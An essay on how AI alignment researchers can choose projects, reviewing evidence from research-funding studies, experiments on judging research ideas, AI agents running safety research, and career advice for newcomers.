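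The final report of *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covers 710 events. In 61 percent of them, the people doing the work were trying to meet the needs of a specific system. Over 85 percent of the technological events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem. Only a handful of events were undirected research. Directed basic research reached a system about nine years after someone had the idea, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

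The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's undirected research, had an interest in a different answer. It commissioned the Illinois Institute of Technology to write *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a history of five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique in chemistry. This time about 70 percent of the events in these histories were "non-mission" research, which scientists did for the sake of understanding. The history of ferrites, which early computers used for memory, starts with work on crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends in the early 1950s.

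The Hindsight teams considered only work done after 1945, a period of about 20 years at most, while the TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. If undirected research can take 20 years or more to reach a weapon, the Hindsight teams would have missed much of it. The table shows how much of the research in the civilian histories was complete at various times before the innovation.

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission research already done | Mission-oriented research already done |
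|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

With a 20-year limit, the TRACES researchers would have kept 30 percent of the non-mission events and 62 percent of the mission-oriented ones. They would probably have kept at least as large a share of the remaining events, which were development work and so tended to come late. Non-mission research would then have made up roughly 41 to 53 percent of the total instead of 70 percent, or roughly 26 to 48 percent with a ten-year limit.

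The window explains much of the disagreement, but not the whole gap between 70 percent and a handful. The Hindsight teams also compared each weapon with its predecessor, which excluded any science that both weapons used. In *Project Hindsight*, a summary in the journal *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson report that only 10 percent of the innovations behind the improvements existed when the earlier system was designed. That figure is low partly because the teams were looking for what was new. The civilian innovations were also mostly new kinds of product, whereas many of the weapons were better versions of existing ones. An improved missile would probably owe less to recent basic science than the first video recorder did.

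The researchers also had to decide what counted as undirected. Bell Labs physicists invented the transistor while trying to understand semiconductors, at a company that badly wanted a replacement for vacuum tubes. A team could classify their work as either directed or undirected, and each TRACES team made such decisions for itself.

Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the military's results. The foundation studied only five innovations and was not neutral, but the Defense Department was also judging its own spending. Its teams counted every event equally, so the transistor could count for no more than a better component for one missile. The Hindsight report itself warns against using it to argue against basic science. It says that people who wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier probably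 could not have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics.

Neither report can show which kind of research succeeds more often, because both start from things that worked. If nine-tenths of all research is directed and nine-tenths of useful events come from directed research, the two kinds are equally productive. To compare them, we would also have to count the projects that led nowhere. The same limit applies to later work of this kind, such as *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006), which compares the development of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and a portable missile with the original findings.

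The Hindsight report is more useful as evidence about planning. In at least three cases, the military began developing a system after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. For one of these, the Lance missile, 41 percent of the events happened after development had started. The engineers had a definite goal, long experience and an earlier missile to work from, and they still misjudged what they would have to find out. They could recover because they found the gaps during development and paid for more research. An alignment researcher who works backward from impact should expect to misjudge at least as much and leave time to revise the plan.

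The report also describes the scientific work that the most systems relied on, including information theory, inertial guidance and the transistor. Most of this work was independent of any particular weapon. The people guiding it had no planned series of steps leading to one missile, but they knew in detail what problems design engineers faced.

### Longer grants and freedom to change course

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder of biomedical research, chooses scientists rather than projects and lets them decide what to study. It appoints them for five years, reviews them leniently the first time, and continues their funding for a while if it doesn't renew their appointment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, mostly funds projects that scientists have described in advance, on a shorter cycle and with less tolerance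 for failure. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso asked whether the institute's terms lead to different science.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists who are already doing unusually well, so comparing them with everyone on an NIH grant would be unfair. "Incentives and Creativity" instead compares 73 scientists the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with a group drawn from 393 others who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. It gives more weight to award winners whose records made them look like probable Howard Hughes appointees, then compares how the two groups' output changed over time.

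The Howard Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than expected based on the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less often than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' ages. Their research moved toward topics new to them.

The share of papers that became major hits rose by about 40 percent, while the share that flopped hardly changed. People often cite these results as showing that freedom brings more hits and more failures, but the number of flops grew only about as fast as total output. These figures are rough because they combine estimates from separate analyses. They also leave out projects that failed so completely that nobody wrote a paper about them, which is probably how many bold projects end.

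The weighting can adjust only for differences that appear in a scientist's record. If the institute's reviewers noticed promise that publications and prizes didn't show, some of the effect is due to the scientists, not the funding. The institute also gives its scientists more money, longer grants and the freedom to drop a plan, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

Still, this is better evidence than the two government reports, because it includes unsuccessful papers and compares similar people. It counts against holding researchers to a detailed plan and judging them early. It is weaker evidence on whether they should have a theory of impact, since a Howard Hughes scientist can spend five years trying to cure one disease. It also doesn't show that the DeepMind team's two-week limit is too short, because an early check does less harm when an experiment takes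 a day than when it takes a year.

### Benefits that appear in another area

Each part of the NIH typically deals with a disease or a part of the body, and Congress gives each its own budget. Nearly all NIH spending therefore has a stated purpose, even when the research is basic. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how many company patents this money led to and whether they concerned the disease the money was for.

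Simply comparing spending with patents could be misleading, because an area may get more money because it was already promising. The economists therefore used the agency's funding rules. Committees score applications, and each institute funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are almost equally good, and the economists confirmed that rank did not predict results among the funded grants near it. They looked at the 25 applications on either side. A research area with ten applications in that range could expect five grants, so if it got seven, the extra money was close to random. They then linked the grants to papers, and the papers to patents that cited them or cited similar work.

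An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents from private companies, or roughly one for every two or three grants, with a 95 percent range from about zero to five. It led to 1.4 more patents mainly concerned with the disease the grant was for and 2.2 mainly concerned with other diseases. These add up to more than 2.7, apparently because the two categories overlap. The gap between 1.4 and 2.2 is well within the margin of error, so the safer conclusion is that the benefits were at least about as likely to appear in other diseases as in the one the funder intended.

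Azoulay and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a cancer institute that funds a study of cell division in frog embryos, and the study also helps people who research how tissue regrows. A forecaster who counted only the intended use would miss at least about half of the benefit. This supports Ngo's argument that forecasts of impact leave out uses nobody has thought of yet.

The intended use can still guide a researcher's choice of project. If every project has about twice the value she can foresee, doubling all her estimates doesn't change the ranking. Unforeseen benefits change her choice only when some projects have many more of them than others. Basic research may not have more of them than applied research. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports a related study in which Li, Azoulay and Sampat found no significant difference in how often basic and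 applied grants helped generate patents. The labels "basic" and "applied" may be too crude to identify the projects with the widest uses.

How valuable public research looks in the patent data also depends on whether someone starts from the drugs or from the grants. Among company patents on approved drugs, 42 percent cite research that the NIH funded, which makes public research look essential. But fewer than 5 percent of NIH grants lead to research cited in such a patent, even after 20 years, so someone who starts from the grants will think that public research seldom produces anything. Both views can be right, because each drug draws on many papers and most papers contribute to no drug.

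In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Li and Sampat identified the grants that NIH would probably have cut under a much smaller budget because reviewers had ranked them lowest. More than half of the small-molecule drugs approved from 2000 to 2023 had patents that cited work from at least one of these grants. A citation doesn't prove that anyone needed the cited work, but the result suggests that funders who cut the lowest-ranked projects may lose useful research.

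### What it costs to change topic

Working backward may lead a researcher to a subject she knows little about. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated how reluctant scientists are to move to less familiar subjects. The NIH sometimes sets aside money for a topic it has chosen and invites applications. Myers compared each topic with what scientists had already published and looked at how the amount of money offered affected who applied.

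Myers found that scientists mostly applied for grants close to their existing work, and that it took much more money to attract those whose work was even slightly less related. This makes it expensive for a funder to redirect a field. But the targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost, so the study isn't an argument against directed funding.

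It measures what scientists will accept, which depends on their tastes and fears as well as on the work they would lose. For an individual, the lost time is easier to estimate. A researcher with two years to work who needs nine months to learn a new subject has 15 useful months left, so the new subject has to be worth 1.6 times as much per month as the old one. With five years to work, the ratio is about 1.2, and with one year it is 4. A newcomer with no specialism loses much less by choosing the subject she thinks matters most.

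### Research that aims at both use and understanding

Donald Stokes, a political scientist, thought the contrast between basic and applied research was a mistake. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he asks separately whether a researcher is trying to understand something fundamental and whether the researcher has a use in mind, which gives four combinations.

| | No use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
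| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr, on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur, on microbes |
| **Does not** | Careful study of particular facts, such as a guide to birds | Thomas Edison, on electric lighting |

Pasteur studied why vats of beet juice failed to ferment properly, how wine spoiled and what was killing silkworms. People were paying to have these practical problems solved, and his work on them helped establish the germ theory of disease. A funder who classed his research as either basic or applied would have missed that it was both.

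The scientists whom the Hindsight teams credited with the most widely used advances mostly fit Pasteur's box, since they did general research while knowing what engineers needed. An alignment researcher who asks why training makes a model's written reasoning vaguer could be in the same position, because she would learn something about how training shapes reasoning and people who monitor models would want the answer. Exploring in a robustly useful setting, as the DeepMind team advises, is a way to find such questions.

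Stokes's scheme helps less when the two aims conflict. Many alignment projects offer only one of them, such as a cheap monitor that a company could install next month or a mathematical theory of agents with no apparent user, and the table gives no way to choose between them. The scheme also sorts research by motive, which people can easily restate after they know the result. And people remember Pasteur, like Newton and Darwin, because he succeeded. The scheme does show that a researcher who gives up one aim should have a reason, because pursuing one aim doesn't always require giving up the other.

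### How much of this applies to alignment

The time lags are the most obvious difference. In the NIH data, only about 20 percent of the grants awarded in the early 1980s led to research relevant to a patent within ten years, compared with nearly 40 percent of grants from the early 1990s. If AGI arrives within five years, most benefits on that schedule would come too late.

But alignment researchers don't have to wait for clinical trials or build missiles. Steering went from early demonstrations on a small maze-solving network to use in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in less than three years. The lags in medicine therefore don't predict the lags in alignment well. It's still useful for a researcher choosing an exploratory project to ask how many other discoveries people would have to make before they could use hers.

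In a large field such as biomedical research, an unexpected finding also has a good chance of reaching somebody who can use it. If each research group has a 1 percent chance of picking up a finding, at least one of 1,000 groups will almost certainly do so, but with 50 groups the chance is only 39 percent. Alignment is a smaller field, so researchers who hope for unforeseen uses have more reason to publish clearly and tell people who might need the result.

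The 2.2 patents in other disease areas are a benefit in medicine, but an alignment researcher can't assume that her own spillovers will be beneficial. Many more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so they may be the most likely to find an unforeseen use for her work. Interpretability findings have already helped people build stronger models.

Impact is also harder to measure in alignment research. Medical researchers can check whether a drug keeps patients alive instead of relying only on patents and citations, but alignment researchers have no such check. A funder who copied the Howard Hughes study by rewarding highly cited alignment papers would learn which papers other researchers liked, and might support a popular line of work that doesn't reduce risk.

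All these studies compare ways of funding many people, so their lessons apply more directly to funders than to individual researchers. A funder with 100 projects that each have a 5 percent chance of success can be almost sure that at least one will work. A researcher who completes four such projects over several years has an 81 percent chance that all of them will fail. If she cares only about the expected reduction in risk, the chance of failing every time shouldn't change her choice, but she may need a success to keep her job or get another grant. Funders who want people to take such chances have to make sure their careers can survive failure, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does.

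Funders also have good reason not to agree with one another too much. When the Hindsight teams looked into important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognised experts, they found fairly often that the scientist's peers had known about the approach and disagreed about its merit, so the scientist broke away and found money elsewhere. The report recommends several sources of funding for every discipline. In a field as small as alignment, a few funders with the same theory of impact could unintentionally leave such researchers with no other source of money.

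The Howard Hughes result gives an individual researcher a reason to want the freedom to change course, but it comes from people who had already shown that they could choose good problems. Nobody knows whether the same freedom would help someone on a first project. A researcher can get some of the benefit by agreeing with a mentor or funder on the problem to solve, leaving the method open, and setting a date to reconsider both.

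## Experiments on judging research ideas in advance

A researcher who works backward has to rank projects before anyone has carried them out. The largest record of such attempts comes from the NIH committees described in the previous section, which score every application before the agency decides what to fund.

*Big Names or Big Ideas*, a 2015 paper by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, compares the peer-review scores of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants with what the grants later produced. A score one standard deviation worse went with 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. The pattern held after they adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, so the reviewers were not just favoring famous scientists.

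Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data in 2016, looking only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent because the agency now rejects most applications outside that range. Within this group, the scores were a poor guide to which grants would be productive.

Both results can be right, because a real difference in averages may help little with a single choice. Suppose a grant typically gets three times as many citations as expected from its score, or a third as many. If one grant scores a standard deviation better than another, it will get more citations only about 54 percent of the time. That advantage is useful to an agency that funds thousands of grants, but an individual choosing between two projects would hardly notice it.

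Neither study could follow the applications that the NIH turned down, so reviewers may still be much better at recognising hopeless projects than at ranking good ones. That would suit a researcher who uses a theory of impact mainly to rule projects out.

### Ratings before and after the work

Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang tested ideas more directly in their 2025 paper *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 natural language processing researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

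When reviewers saw only the proposals, they preferred the model's ideas to the human ideas. After the projects were carried out, ratings for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many of these measures.

Reviewers overrated one kind of idea more than the other, which changed the order of the ideas, so ranking by first impressions would have led them to the wrong projects. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 43 projects, and the final ratings are still opinions about short papers.

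*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger comparison. It compares more than 90,000 proposals, which six language models wrote from the literature available in 2025, with papers that researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models took up many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the proposals and papers blind rated the proposals lower, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. A well-written plan is therefore weak evidence that the project will work, particularly now that a model can write one in a minute.

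The proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper got the worst ratings. This suggests that most of them were poor ideas rather than opportunities people had missed, although reviewers may also be harder on ideas that nobody in their field is pursuing.

### How well safety researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgment of AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 safety questions, 135 in all. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them judged each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it.

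Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair 53 percent of the time, which is about chance. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68 percent, only for judgments that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

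| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
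| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or unfamiliarity with earlier work, which people could fix by taking more time. Another 44 percent came from different expectations or weights, which more careful reading won't remove. One reader's verdict is therefore a poor guide to the next reader's, so a researcher who sends out a two-page plan, as Ethan Perez recommends, should ask several people for their reasons.

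The benchmark uses only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77 percent of these pairs. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83 percent.

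They then asked 19 AI models to choose. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60 percent. The others scored from about 41 percent upward, and none of them was clearly different from chance. Fable 5's score may also be partly luck. A model that guesses on 92 pairs has about a 4 percent chance of doing that well, so there is a roughly even chance that at least one of 19 independent guessers would. However, Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when allowed to reason longer, and it improved in much the same way when it scored proposals one at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

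The comparison with people isn't entirely fair to the models, because the models worked alone, while the people discussed the proposals and their score excludes every case in which nobody felt sure. People working alone on the full set of proposals also did about as well as chance. Still, the result shows that the models can't yet replace a conversation between two experienced colleagues.

### Why agreement is not impact

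Baig and colleagues measure agreement because nobody knows which proposals would reduce the risk most. But experts who agree can all be wrong. Suppose the experts' choice is the more useful project 60 percent of the time, and a judge matches their choice 77 percent of the time, whether or not the experts are right. The judge would then pick the more useful project only 55 percent of the time.

The scoring guide widens the gap between a proposal's score and its effect on the risk. A proposal scored 5 if it resembled the work of a full-time safety researcher and 1 if it resembled typical language model output. That is a reasonable test of quality, but a polished proposal can still do little to reduce the risk.

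The experts' choices also seem to depend heavily on novelty. When Baig and colleagues had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important, more novel and easier to complete, the experts tended to prefer the proposals rated more novel and harder to complete. The models' importance ratings hardly predicted the experts' choices. The models may be bad at judging importance, but the experts may also have rewarded novelty, which someone working backward from impact has no reason to value for its own sake.

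Citations are an alternative to expert opinion, but they have problems too. *TastyBench* tested whether language models could predict which of two papers would gather citations faster. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* also suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure of research taste.

TASTE also includes a small test of backchaining. The model that wrote its proposals had instructions to "backwards-chain" from making transformative AI go well to problems that need solving today, and then to forward-chain from possible approaches to current work. In a side experiment, researchers compared proposals from the full system, which also included background papers and several rounds of filtering, with proposals the same model wrote without the instructions, papers or filtering. They preferred each kind about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the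 time, so the experiment was too noisy to show whether the instructions helped.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals from a different AI system in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship programme, without telling the selectors. Baig and colleagues had picked these two as the best of 40. One came 37th out of 74, and the other last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how much two groups of informed people can disagree about the same idea.

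### Tasks with measurable results

In their 2025 paper *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues checked predictions about research ideas against experimental results instead of opinions. They collected pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had performed better on the same benchmarks. On pairs from natural language processing, human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance, while a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen's team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers was right 64.4 percent of the time. On the full set of 1,585 test pairs, the trained model was right 77 percent of the time. Ordinary models such as o3 did no better than chance, so the skill came from training on past results.

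That training was possible because thousands of experiments had known outcomes. Nobody could assemble 6,000 pairs of alignment projects and say which project in each pair had done more to prevent a catastrophe. Published papers are also a favourable sample, and the trained model's accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6 percent.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, looked at a later stage of research, in which someone already has a problem and must decide what to try next. They wrote eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The human or model in the role of researcher only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used to train AI. The measure was

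*computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach the same score.*

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it needed less than half the computing time of the best expert on each task, out of 24 experts in all. The score is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and its 95 percent range is 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

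These tasks gave the model an accurate score for each thing it tried, which alignment researchers usually lack. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks and told the model only that one existed, so it had to guess what counted as success. Efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts were not tested without the score.

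Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. They could therefore partly predict a result but usually still had to run the experiment.

Some of the differences between good and poor attempts apply to people too. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down a predicted result and the conditions for stopping. It then seemed to use its computing time more efficiently, although the gain could have been due to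 chance.

### When agents compete with researchers' ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested ideas for safety research in the same way. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to train the failure out of a small model, trying them and sharing their results.

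For comparison, 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented them. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and a typical measurement was off by 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

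The human researchers often couldn't tell in advance what would work, even though they had relevant publications and were proposing methods for a precisely defined problem. For three of the seven failures, no human idea improved all the benchmarks while leaving the model's general abilities intact. Forecasting how a project will affect an AI company's decisions several years from now is much harder.

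A good starting idea also mattered less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. The agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, so starting with a poor one did little harm.

### Whether cheap experiments make judgment less valuable

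Judging ideas in advance matters less when researchers can try many of them. Suppose one of ten ideas will work. A researcher with no judgment has a 10 percent chance of picking it, and one with good judgment has, say, a 30 percent chance. If each can try five ideas, their chances rise to 50 percent and perhaps 80 percent. If each can try all ten, both will find it.

Having agents try many ideas works only if they can recognise the one that works. Suppose agents try 1,000 safety methods, of which ten would help with future models, and the available test passes 90 percent of the useful methods and 10 percent of the useless ones. Then 108 methods pass, of which only nine are useful. If someone with good judgment first narrows the list to 100 methods that include five of the useful ones, about 14 pass, and four or five of those are useful. She loses half of the useful methods but has far fewer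 to check by some slower means. If no slower check exists and she has to pick from the methods that passed, her chance of picking a useful one is about one in three, instead of one in twelve.

When ideas take little effort to test, trying many of them therefore makes sense if results are easy to measure, and judgment becomes more valuable if they aren't. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what the agents find. In their experiments, agents that aimed at only one benchmark produced methods that did not carry over to other tests. Under this arrangement, the most important decision is choosing a good proxy task, which still requires someone to work backward from the danger.

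An agent can write code for very little money, but computing time is still limited. In TasteVal, a researcher with twice the skill at choosing experiments gets as much from one hour on a processor as someone else gets from two. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took about 30 minutes to train on one processor. They expect some failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and nobody will be able to try hundreds of fixes for those.

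### Agents that choose the same things

If thousands of agents choose projects, the narrowing described earlier could become much worse, because many of them are copies of the same few models. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five language models and five ways of prompting or organising agents to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from medicine to sociology. They gave the agents five related papers to start from and asked them for new ideas. They converted each idea and each human paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distances between these lists.

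| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from others in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The models' ideas were closer together than the human papers in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. Using several models didn't help much, since ideas from different models were still closer together than human papers were. Four of the five models were fairly small, so stronger ones might do better, although GPT-5.4, the strongest that Tang and Yang tried, produced the narrowest range of ideas.

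Part of the second gap may come from how the human papers were selected. Each cited at least one of the starting papers, but people often cite a paper on a different subject for a single method or fact. The agents were given all five starting papers as their topic. But the first gap is in the same direction and does not depend on citations.

Scientists who use AI tools may be narrowing their fields too. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 percent smaller. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may not have caused all of the difference in output. The study covers decades of older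 AI methods as well as language models. If the pattern holds, each scientist has a good reason to use AI even though science as a whole explores less.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment mostly settled on similar methods. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and 95 percent of those for reducing power seeking used one family of techniques. Scores kept rising as the ideas became slightly less varied, so the similarity did little visible harm. Starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't improve the results. In two further searches that accepted only unusual methods, the winners did as well as or better than the earlier ones on the target benchmarks. In a separate audit, the unusual method did much better for power seeking but worse for flattery. Agents that optimize the same measurable target can apparently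 use similar methods without much harm, at least when the usual method works.

Crowding matters more when agents choose among all the problems in a field. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment by Averroes Labs in which 120 agents each picked an AI safety project. Their choices were as crowded as if they had spread evenly over about 60 projects. If 120 agents chose independently from 60 equally likely projects, they would cover only about 52, and the remaining agents would duplicate work.

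Averroes Labs then had agents divide the field into several options, weight each by how promising it looked, and let a random number generator choose, repeating this until they reached a single project. Their choices were as spread out as if each agent had picked at random from about 890 equally likely projects, which would give about 112 different projects from 120 agents. Agents that listed the options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help, so the extra spread came from the random draw.

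The draw sometimes sends an agent to a project it considers worse, and Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much value this loses. By a rough calculation, if a second copy of a project is worth nothing, 112 projects chosen by the draw are worth more than 52 favourites as long as the average drawn project has more than about 46 percent of the value of the average favourite. Repeating important work has some value, which would raise that threshold. The draw would be a bad idea for a single researcher in an empty field, because nobody else would duplicate their work.

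The page that reports this is part of an experiment. It contains a letter recommending the random draw to AI agents. Fantl and colleagues improved the letter by showing about 50 versions to roughly 5,300 agents and checking which agents followed the advice. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. An agent's choice of project can therefore depend on the wording of a web page's title, whatever reasons the agent gives. A researcher who asks an agent what to work on should find out what the agent read, and should expect that other people who asked got much the same answer.

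## Choosing early projects to build skills and career capital

A project can be worth doing even if nobody uses the result, because the researcher may do better work afterwards. This matters most for newcomers. A beginner's first paper will rarely change what an AI company does, but by working on it she can learn to run experiments, meet a collaborator or find out that she dislikes research.

An early project can build a researcher's *career capital*, meaning the skills, reputation, contacts and credentials that make her later work more valuable. The argument for building it holds only if she learns something from the project, her later work needs what she learned, and she does that work while it can still reduce the risk from AI.

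### What different projects build

A project that builds one kind of career capital may do little for another.

| What she wants to gain | A suitable project |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | A short one with quick results, such as reproducing a published experiment |
| Research taste | One in which she chooses the question, predicts the answer and finds out whether she was right |
| Credentials | One she can finish and publish |
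| Contacts and references | One she does closely with people whose judgment employers trust |
| Evidence of personal fit | A brief trial of a kind of work she has not done before |

A researcher who reproduces a published experiment practises writing and debugging code but hardly uses her research taste, because someone else chose the question. Choosing her own question may improve her taste even if the project fails, but she may then have nothing to show an employer.

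Skills also differ in how long they take to learn. Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* lists four skill sets: software engineering, turning research ideas into working models, directing machine learning research, and theory. Strong software engineers can typically learn to build models. Learning to direct research or do theory takes much longer and involves working with experienced researchers in a PhD programme or a company's laboratory.

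*FAQ* (Shah, 2021) distinguishes research leads, who set agendas, from research helpers, who carry out the leads' projects. Leads rely more on taste, while helpers rely more on technical skill. Leads usually, but not always, have a PhD in AI or something similar. Few helpers later become leads, so a newcomer who wants to set her own agenda may not get there by working as a helper.

### Advice for newcomers

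An AGI safety course that includes part of Gleave's guide tells participants, "When in doubt, prioritize upskilling." Its organisers think that skilled people can do very well in machine learning and alignment without credentials, and that skilled people's work is much more valuable. They accept that prioritizing upskilling may mean less direct impact in the early years, provided participants feel confident that their intentions won't change.

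Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* puts personal fit first. He thinks the difference between a great and a mediocre fit outweighs other differences in impact between most pairs of AGI safety jobs. A newcomer can find her fit by doing something concrete with fast feedback and seeing how quickly she makes progress. If Ngo is right, even a failed project can be valuable if it steers her away from work that doesn't suit her.

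In his 2025 guidance for people entering interpretability, Neel Nanda recommends spending at most a month full-time on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects that take one to five days each. After that, he suggests working in sprints of one or two weeks and dropping the project at the end of a sprint unless it looks truly promising. He advises beginners to start with the skills that give the fastest feedback. Beginners find out almost immediately whether their code runs, but they may wait months to learn whether they chose a good question. They can therefore put off developing research taste and take a question from a mentor or extend a published paper. Nanda also warns that novices often become confident in a research direction before they have learned to doubt bad ones.

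A researcher near the end of a PhD in AI governance told early-career colleagues that 80 to 100 percent of their project ideas were bad. The researcher recommended writing down at least ten ideas, asking someone senior to rank the best few, and treating an offer of supervision from a respected researcher as a very strong reason to take a project. Ethan Perez gives a similar warning to juniors who work bottom-up without a mentor.

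Supervision is hard to get. In late 2025 the mentoring programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said organisations had too few senior people to train the juniors who wanted to join. Employers therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and relied most on references from trusted colleagues who had worked with the applicant. A good supervisor may matter more to a newcomer than a somewhat better topic, because the supervisor can improve her work and vouch for it.

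### Which subjects teach the most

In 2020 Andrew Critch scored ten research areas on how much contributions to them would help prevent an AI catastrophe. Critch separately scored each area's *educational value*, meaning how much more effective a researcher who cares about such risks would become by learning about the area or contributing to it. The table shows six of the ten areas.

| Area | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Educational value (out of 10) |
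|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 |
| Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 6 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Teaching machines what people prefer | 1 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 |

Across all ten areas, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.1, so by Critch's scoring, someone who picked an area for its direct usefulness would learn little more than someone who picked at random.

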